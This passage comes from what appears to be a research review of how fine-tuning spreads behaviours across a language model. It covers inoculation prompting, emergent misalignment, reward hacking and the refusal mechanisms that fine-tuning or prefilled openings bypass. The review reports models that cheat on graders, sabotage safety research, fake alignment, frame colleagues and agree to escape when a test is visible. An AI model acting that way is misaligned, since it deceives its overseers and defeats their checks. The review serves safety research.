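In another experiment, the model was first trained to answer web texts under one system prompt as it would under another, and then taught the behaviours. The table shows the results for the playful mentor prompt.

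| Training beforehand | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward hacking narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor imitates the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor imitates one of three other roles | 0.0100–0.0137 | 55.0–60.4 | 11.3–14.0 | 7.4–11.6 |
| An unrelated role imitates another | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

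Imitating the default gave the lowest narrowness for all three behaviours, as the Persona Hierarchy Model predicts. In the control (last row), extra training lowered sycophancy narrowness by 9 points while barely changing the distance. Goblins stayed fairly narrow even after the distance had fallen by 94%, so something other than the persona must have linked them to the prompt.

### Which part of the input carries the behaviour?

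Zhao and colleagues then looked for the part of the input that the learned behaviour depended on. They used activation patching, which here meant running a fine-tuned model and replacing its activations at one layer with those of the original model. They did this either at the system prompt or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply.

For both goblins and reward hacking, patching the system prompt removed more of the behaviour in models where it had spread little to other system prompts, while patching the reply marker removed more in models where it had spread. In a model trained to reward hack under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the reply marker at layer 16 cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%. The reply marker is the same under every system prompt, so a behaviour that depends on it should appear under many of them.

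### Holding the default persona in place

If behaviours spread through the default persona, keeping that persona unchanged should contain them. Zhao and colleagues' persona-preserving regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL(original model ‖ trained model)

The KL term compares the two models' responses without a system prompt. The researchers tested it on behaviours that were taught under "You are a helpful assistant" and otherwise spread widely. In Qwen3-4B, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and reward hacking fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. Both behaviours became slightly more common under the training prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, reward hacking under other prompts was still 24.5%, down from 87.1%.

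The penalty also reduced the spread of misaligned answers to other system prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice with an arbitrary system prompt, such as one giving a session number. Under other prompts, 28–49% of its answers to general questions were misaligned without the penalty, compared with 2–5% with it. Without the penalty, then, an arbitrary prompt did much less to limit the spread of misaligned answers than the mentor prompt did for goblins. Starting rates cannot explain the difference, because both behaviours are rare before fine-tuning, but differences in the models or prompts might.

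A last experiment used reinforcement learning on programming problems. The grader gave full marks to any answer that supplied its own test function, whether or not the solution worked. After ordinary GRPO training, Qwen3-4B exploited this flaw in 42–55% of its answers across four prompts, including 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model then rarely produced the exploit, so training rarely rewarded it.

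A standard penalty for departing from the original model also eliminated the exploit, but accuracy was 39–42%, compared with 43–45% with the new penalty. That difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately ties an unwanted behaviour to a prompt that the model won't see in use, by asking for the behaviour only during fine-tuning. One of the two 2025 papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, tested this on markers and on misalignment.

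In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals, the model later answered in Spanish, with almost no text in capitals.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour caused by each of three emergent misalignment datasets, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow behaviour.

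Tan and colleagues' explanation, which matches the earlier calculation, is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so the model has less to learn from them. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this surprise directly, as a model's average loss per token. On answers from an "evil" character, the loss fell from 3.70 to 3.36 with an instruction to be evil, but rose to 3.83 with a neutral instruction.

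Earlier training can give a prompt this inoculating effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model to respond in Spanish to the prompt "You are Bob" and in capitals to "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals.

### Behaviours that a prompt cannot produce

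If this explanation is right, an instruction should protect better when it already makes the model show the behaviour. The correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 that Wichers and colleagues found support this. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, examined three cases in which instructions could not reliably produce the behaviour:

- hate speech, which a safety-trained model refused to write;
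- writing in a cipher that the model did not know;
- sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions poorly.

Inoculation prompting was among the least effective methods in these tests, and it failed to suppress hate speech. Post-training that opposes a behaviour can therefore make inoculation against it harder. Inoculation also failed on the cipher, which nothing in earlier training opposed, so its success depends on whether an instruction can produce the behaviour.

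Riché and colleagues had more success with an "inoculation adapter". They trained a LoRA adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour, kept it frozen in the model during the main fine-tuning, and then removed it. This suppressed hate speech and the cipher, and partly suppressed sycophancy in the base model.

Inoculation also does little to reduce a behaviour that a model already has. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the evil character's answers, inoculation cut its evil score from 91.7 to 31.6 out of 100. In a model that already had the character, the same method lowered the score by only 0.7 points compared with ordinary training. Using one fixed instruction instead of three lowered it more, but still modestly.

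This matters for sycophancy, which many assistants show before any fine-tuning. On a rebuilt version of the greatest common divisor test, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written instruction with a learned label, and reports success against reward hacking but not against sycophancy on this kind of problem.

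Some of inoculation's apparent success may not depend on what the instruction asks for. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training under any fixed prompt can stop a behaviour from appearing without that prompt. Rewording the instruction from example to example reduced this effect. But an arbitrary prompt is not always enough. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, random and neutral instructions left 95–97% of the evil character's expression. They also found that changing the system prompt between training and testing removed much of the expression that remained after inoculation.

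### Misbehaviour that returns under similar cues

A model that behaves well under ordinary prompts may still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found this after three treatments that seemed to prevent emergent misalignment.

One treatment mixed bad training data with good. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without a system prompt. With a system prompt instruction to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. Another treatment, further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, left the rate near zero without that instruction and at 0.41% with it.

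The third was inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data containing answers that matched Hitler's biography, each in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this when the model had no system prompt. With the same instruction at test time, the rate was nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often led the model to adopt the Hitler persona again.

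The results varied widely between training runs. After training with a different inoculation instruction, the character returned only under prompts very close to that instruction. The rate of misalignment also depended on which model wrote the training answers. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, 21.6% of its replies under the inoculation prompt were misaligned if another model had written the answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

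Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when earlier training has linked a behaviour more strongly with misalignment. Their three cases fit this suggestion, since inoculation worked least well for the Hitler case, better for insecure code and best for lies about trivia. But the Hitler figure counts how often the model claims to be Hitler, while the other two count misaligned answers, so comparing them gives only weak support for the suggestion.

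Riché and colleagues' basic inoculation adapter left no new triggers of this kind in three tests. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) instead keeps the written instruction, but only for training examples that contain the unwanted behaviour. The other examples get neutral, unrelated or negated prompts.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a base model, before post-training, that a special token marks a context in which AI systems may misbehave. They then trained it on risky advice with that token in the prompt. Without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not learned the token's meaning. Harmless styles in the same data, such as writing in German, still spread to prompts without the token. But ordinary inoculation prompting did better overall, and prompts similar to the training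 prompt brought back some of the misbehaviour.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5 models against either a marker (capital letters) or a realistic behaviour (emergent misalignment), then compared how each returned under many system prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the misalignment rate was 1.2% without a system prompt and 48.1% under the original inoculation prompt.

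Kwon and colleagues also measured how similar the model's activations on each prompt were to those during inoculated training. The rank correlation between this similarity and how often the behaviour returned was 0.77–0.89 for misalignment and 0.90–0.92 for capitals. Similarity in wording and meaning, measured by a separate text model, predicted misalignment less well (0.51–0.67) and did not help predict capitals (−0.24 to −0.19). The study tested only Qwen2.5 models and these two behaviours, but the difference between the two measures is large for capitals. Searching for hidden triggers by similar wording alone would miss many of them, even for a simple marker like capitals.

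## Why can training against a disposition change a model's whole character?

Narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misbehaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. The usual explanation is that the trained behaviour is out of character for the Assistant persona, and that a different character explains the training data more simply than an exception to the Assistant's usual behaviour would. The evidence partly supports this, but what a behaviour implies about character seems to matter more than whether post-training discouraged it. At least one model also learned to cheat without much change in its other behaviour.

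### The argument in steps

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the argument for Anthropic, while crediting the idea to earlier writers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a text often requires predicting what the people in it will do.
2. Post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.
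3. Each fine-tuning example shows the Assistant giving a certain response to a certain prompt, so it is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.
4. If the old Assistant would not have given that response, training makes the model simulate a character who would.
5. That character also differs from the old one in other ways, so the model's behaviour changes on subjects that the training data never mentioned.

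A short calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the Assistant is either well-meaning or malicious. After n training examples,

log-odds of malicious = starting log-odds + n · ln( P(response | malicious) / P(response | well-meaning) )

Suppose the odds that a model's character is malicious rather than well-meaning start at one to a million. Suppose also that a malicious character puts a security hole in half of its code, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake 5% of the time. Each insecure training example then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so after six examples the two characters are equally likely. If post-training had cut the well-meaning character's rate to 0.1%, each example would multiply the odds by 500, and three would be enough. Earlier training against insecure code can therefore make a change of character easier, because it makes insecure code stronger evidence against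 the well-meaning character. It could also lower the starting odds of malice, which would make the change harder.

A neutral marker, such as mentioning goblins, should have no such effect. Well-meaning and malicious characters mention goblins about equally rarely, so the ratio is 1 and no number of examples changes the odds. Sycophancy should have a small effect, because the Assistant already shows it fairly often.

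The calculation leaves out the possibility that the Assistant is well-meaning except when it writes code. This predicts the training data as well as malice does, so the outcome depends on which was more probable before fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters that the model can already simulate, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes. Pretraining text presumably contains many malicious people and few who sabotage code but are otherwise kind. Still, Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to treat fine-tuning as only updating on evidence, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain.

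### Insecure code and its controls

The best-known example comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper that extends work they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security vulnerability and didn't mention it. On new coding tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

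It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, so coding data alone was not responsible. Training on the same insecure code did not have it either when the user had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

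The third control was a model trained to comply with harmful requests. This goes directly against refusal training, but it did not produce the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so even in its case "whole character" is an overstatement.

### Behaviours that post-training did not oppose

Training a model on some behaviours changes its character even though developers had no reason to oppose those behaviours in post-training. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then fine-tuned another copy on the results without the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The second copy gave misaligned answers, most often when the question was formatted like the training data. Fine-tuning on numbers from a GPT-4o without the evil instruction produced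 almost no misalignment. The associations may not be the cause, since subliminal learning could have the same effect.

Marks and colleagues describe a harmless case in which a model trained to use archaic bird names also said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that training on a dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, causes emergent misalignment.

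| Behaviour in the training data | Did post-training oppose it? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that nobody requested | Probably | Broad misalignment |
| Insecure code on request | Probably less | No similar misalignment |
| Help with harmful requests | Yes, strongly | No similar misalignment in Betley and colleagues' test |
| Numbers from a model told to be evil | Probably not | Misalignment, mostly in similar formats |
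| Unpopular tastes | Probably not | Broad misalignment |
| Archaic bird names | Probably not | Answers typical of the nineteenth century |

In these cases, whether post-training opposed a behaviour is a poor guide to whether training on it changes the model's character. What the behaviour suggests about the speaker is a better guide, but such a suggestion is easy to find once the result is known. For example, few people would have predicted that a taste for bad recorder music implies malice. The result for harmful requests is also unsettled, because anti-refusal training did cause some emergent misalignment in the helpful-only study.

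A marker can therefore be neutral towards post-training and still be evidence of the speaker's character. Mentions of goblins might suggest a playful speaker, as they did under OpenAI's Nerdy personality. A typeset box around an answer suggests very little about the speaker, so it is a safer marker for experiments on character.

### Misaligned-persona features

If fine-tuning reuses characters from pretraining, the fine-tuned model should contain traces of them. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for these traces with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. The researchers trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and checked which features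 had become more active.

The researchers shortlisted the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, and tested the effect of strengthening each one. Ten had a particularly strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In mixtures of good and bad training data, the feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the model still gave no misaligned answers.

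This is good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something the model learned in pretraining, though it doesn't point to a single villainous character. Several of the ten features respond to sarcasm or satire, and models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

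Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened ones for the assistant's identity. Strengthening individual features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Vetter and colleagues also traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. On the persona account, this may be because only the answers, which are given in the Assistant's place, are evidence about the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is the structure of the answers or their model-generated wording.

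In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on either answers from an "evil" character or merely incorrect advice, about the same three subjects. Training on the evil character's answers produced far more misalignment and left general knowledge intact, while training on incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment and made the models less accurate.

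This supports the persona account less than it appears to. A model trained on evil answers about health that then gives evil answers about careers has generalised, but this is much less surprising than a model giving evil answers after training only on insecure code. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also conflicts with OpenAI's results for GPT-4o. Su and colleagues did find that sycophantic and fact-inventing characters showed up more strongly on new subjects than the evil one. This fits the idea that favoured traits spread further than opposed ones, although the traits may also have started at different levels.

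### Is the narrow solution harder to learn?

The argument assumes that training produces a broad change of character more easily than a narrow exception. Soligo and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence from Soligo and colleagues as showing that the broad change is the more efficient and more stable solution.

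Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They hoped that some runs would learn the advice equally well with less harm elsewhere, but none did to a meaningful extent. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the model fitted its training data better.

The search covered one model, one dataset and one training setting, so it can't show that narrow solutions are always hard to reach. When a model was trained on risky financial advice, Zhao and colleagues' persona-preserving penalty kept most of the resulting misalignment from appearing under other system prompts. A narrower solution therefore exists, but ordinary training did not produce it.

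Another result from Zhang and colleagues doesn't fit the persona account well. They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Good chemistry answers are little evidence of malice, so part of the effect may come from the model losing some of its earlier safety training, which can happen with any fine-tuning.

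### Character change or ordinary generalisation?

Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's answers were less evil the further a question was from the training prompts, so they reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in twelve combinations, and tested them on 822 questions from real users. For each question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts. This distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how evil the fine-tuned model's answer was.

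They then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with instructing four of the models to be evil. With the instruction, the average correlation was only −0.08, though it varied from −0.66 to +0.69 between models. If fine-tuning had produced the same generally evil character as the instruction, distance should not have mattered so consistently in the fine-tuned models.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported results from the layer of each model with the strongest correlation. But other results also suggest that distance matters. Rewriting the training data as code instead of advice, with the same content, roughly halved misalignment on average. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on how closely a question resembles the training data, as it would for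 any other learned behaviour.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled if fine-tuning changes the character more in some contexts than in others. The claim that it produces a single, consistent new character is harder to defend. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of misaligned data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned, much like the helpful-only models that still called themselves harmless.

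### Models without safety training

Emergent misalignment does not seem to depend on going against refusal training. OpenAI tested this with a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, removing refusals from its training data and then rewarding it for answering every request. Before fine-tuning, this model had a misalignment score of 7%, mostly because of a few narrow problems. After supervised fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as ordinary GPT-4o did after such training.

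Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The model answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside a small web application for it to complete. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The rate was higher than in the post-trained version of the same model, but the comparison is rough because some answers, such as a line of code that displays "join my cult", could count either as insecure code or as misalignment.

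These results show that neither refusal training nor post-training in general is necessary for the change in character. Earlier training may still matter, though. The helpful-only GPT-4o had still learned to give useful answers, and wrong advice about car repairs goes against that. Even a base model has learned from its pretraining text what kinds of people write sabotaged code.

Safety training may still affect how large the change is, since OpenAI's reinforcement learning caused more misalignment in the helpful-only o3-mini than in the safety-trained one. OpenAI suggests that the starting model matters more here than in supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers. This explanation agrees with the earlier calculation of learning speed. The o3-mini result goes against the idea that stronger opposition leads to a larger change of character.

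### Reward hacking that spread

Insecure code and bad advice are artificial training data, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary training when the tests have loopholes. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned, as Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*.

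Other groups have reproduced this with mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on similar tasks in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the misalignment was uneven. One version of OLMo 3 7B framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials of one scenario, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of questions like those Betley and colleagues used. OpenAI had found a similar pattern in its reward-hacking model, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

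Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. The model became more misaligned only in runs where it learned to cheat.

They also tried to change what cheating implied by training the model, before the reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

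When the documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. If so, the link between cheating and bad character comes from earlier training, and a model's statements about a behaviour are a poor guide to how that behaviour will generalise.

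### Hacker Opus

Learning to cheat does not always change the rest of a model's character. In August 2026, Richard Qi and other Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the resulting model, "Hacker Opus", readily hacked and cheated on graded tasks. On tests that did not involve hacking or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary Opus. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to.

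However, the researchers could get the model to do these things too by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. Its values therefore held only when nothing in the prompt resembled a test, which is similar to the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

It is unclear why cheating stayed more contained here than in MacDiarmid and colleagues' models. Hacker Opus cheated only on graded tasks during training, so "cheat when graded" would explain its training data, but the same was true of the models in which cheating spread. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may treat cheating as a way to pass its training, much as it would treat insecure code that a student had requested for a class. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that Opus's earlier training may have linked cheating with tests more than with malice. There is no direct evidence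 for either explanation.

The blog also discusses a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who distinguishes reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, from plans that a model works out over many steps. On this theory, only reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, because a plan for beating a grader is useless when there is no grader. Zhao and colleagues' experiments give the theory little support. The goblin marker is about as pure a reflex as a model can have, yet it spread less to other system prompts than sycophancy or reward hacking did.

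## What happens inside the model?

Fine-tuning usually seems to bypass a model's disposition to refuse instead of erasing it. When fine-tuning strengthens a trait such as sycophancy, it seems to draw on a representation that the model formed in pretraining. The evidence for both claims is fairly good, although some well-known results have simpler explanations. Researchers have studied neutral markers much less.

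### Directions in activation space

A model's activations at each layer are several thousand numbers for each token, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find the direction that goes with a behaviour, researchers compare average activations on text that shows the behaviour and text that does not:

direction = average with the behaviour − average without it

Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model generates text. If the model then shows more of the behaviour, the direction helps cause the behaviour and is not just correlated with it.

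If fine-tuning erases a disposition, the model's activations should no longer represent it, and restoring it should take about as much training as creating it did. If fine-tuning bypasses the disposition, the activations should still represent it, but it should no longer determine the reply, and a small intervention should bring it back. If fine-tuning reuses something already in the model, the activations should shift mostly along a direction that researchers could have measured beforehand. Fine-tuning could also do two of these at once, for example by reusing a stronger general tendency to comply to bypass refusal.

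### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found each model's refusal direction by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction stopped the models refusing most harmful requests and had little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

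An intervention can therefore switch off refusal while leaving most of the model unchanged, so fine-tuning could plausibly do the same. But Arditi and colleagues edited the models directly, so their result does not show how fine-tuning works. A commenter on *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* who had tried both methods reported that editing preserved a model's other tendencies but left some refusals in place. The commenter usually needed supervised fine-tuning to get full compliance.

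Later work has revised the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment, steering against the direction still left 20% of harmful requests refused, down from 68%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much. Training can also make refusal depend on several directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained three models this way, and in each, four to six of the directions could individually make the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless prompts.

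*Minionese* (2026) summarises another revision, which matters more for fine-tuning: models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. They can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. This could explain why some helpful-only models comply with a harmful request and then disavow the answer.

### How deep safety training goes

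In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared chat models with their base versions on the text of harmful answers and found that the two differed by far the most at the start. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

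Even before safety training, base models usually continue a refusal once their reply starts with one. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1–16.4% when its reply was made to begin with a stock refusal phrase. For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0–14.1%. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making those opening phrases more likely.

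Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People rarely write training examples in which the model starts helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalised for what it would write after one. Reinforcement learning fails to teach a rare marker for the same reason, since it can't reward what the model doesn't produce.

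Fine-tuning can undo such shallow training quickly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. This supports the earlier suggestion that fine-tuning removes refusals easily because it has few tokens to change.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals after the opening. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined a coding model after harmful fine-tuning. For 68 requests, the model still had a 60–90% probability of starting with a refusal, yet 52 of the answers went on to harmful content.

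Safety training does not have to be shallow either. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the difference was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations distinguish harmful text more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's reply. A model's activations can therefore strongly signal harm while it continues to write a harmful answer.

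### Wrappers and routing

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability. They worked with small models whose abilities they knew exactly. One model could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could succeed by counting the original letter and adding a constant.

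Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old ability, and a little more training on the original task quickly restored it too. A simple classifier could also still recover the old answer from the activations. The researchers found similar results in language models trained on simple stories, but those models are much simpler than a chat assistant.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* applies a similar idea to chat models. After Llama 3.1 8B trained on 100 harmless examples, its internal scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but scores for compliance words rose earlier and higher. Training on ten safety examples brought successful attacks back to zero. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The paper concludes that fine-tuning leaves the safety-related representations in place but disrupts their connection to the output.

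Some of the evidence for this is weak. Making the fine-tuned models begin their answers with an apology cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. But Qi, Panda and colleagues found that base models also became much safer when made to begin with a refusal, so pretraining alone could explain much of the drop.

The paper also reports that copying the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. Only the conversion into token scores comes after that layer, so we would expect this result wherever in the network the change had occurred. The internal scores also need careful interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns researchers to consider what they can conclude from the mere presence of information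 in a network.

The quick recovery is better evidence of a bypass, but it needs a comparison with a base model. If a base model also learned to refuse reliably from the same ten examples, the recovery would be weak evidence of what had survived fine-tuning.

Heavy fine-tuning probably also erases some of what the model learned earlier. When the researchers trained all of Llama's weights on 100 harmless examples, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, the score was still 65.3% after 5,000 examples, but the share of attacks that succeeded had risen from 6.2% to 44.8%, which fits a bypass much better than erasure.

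### Emotion probes in helpful-only models

If some of the old disposition survives in a model that now complies, its activations might show signs of conflict. The helpful-only study looked for these signs in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers had the original model write short stories expressing different emotions, then used the stories to train probes, which are simple classifiers that recognise an emotion from the activations.

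The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models pairs of questions. One question might ask which houseplants are toxic, and the other might ask the same thing but add that the user wants to slip some into a roommate's food. Answers to the harmful version activated the probes for guilt and desperation more strongly and those for happiness and calm less strongly, but guilt and desperation still generally stayed below calm. The researchers conclude that the models' calm answers probably do not mask strong negative emotions.

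That conclusion depends on comparing the raw values of different probes, which the researchers note vary greatly between layers. The difference in probe values between harmful and harmless questions is more reliable, and it was about as large in models with character training as in those with only anti-refusal training. This difference shows the models still distinguish the two kinds of request, but it may not reflect anything like guilt about complying, because a probe could also respond to the subject of poisoning a roommate.

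### A geometric account of harmless fine-tuning

Training on mathematics or summaries should rarely damage refusals if only a few combinations of a model's weights matter for them. Among billions of weights, a random change would almost entirely miss those combinations. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation of why damage occurs anyway. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

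loss of safe behaviour ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the model's safe answers are to each combination of weights. Harmless training may start at right angles to the sensitive combinations, but its path can curve towards them as the gradient changes. If t is the amount of training, the distance moved in the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as t² early on. The loss depends on the square of that distance, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training multiplies it by 16. Training that pushes directly on refusals from the start causes damage that grows as t², so doubling it multiplies the damage by 4.

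This result assumes that the path curves towards the sensitive combinations, and Springer and colleagues did not test the fourth-power law in their experiments. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much each change in the weights overlapped with the sensitive combinations. When they trained all the weights, bad medical and financial advice overlapped about as much as openly harmful data, and most harmless data overlapped much less. The measure missed one harmful case, a set of 100 ordinary instructions that the researchers selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data.

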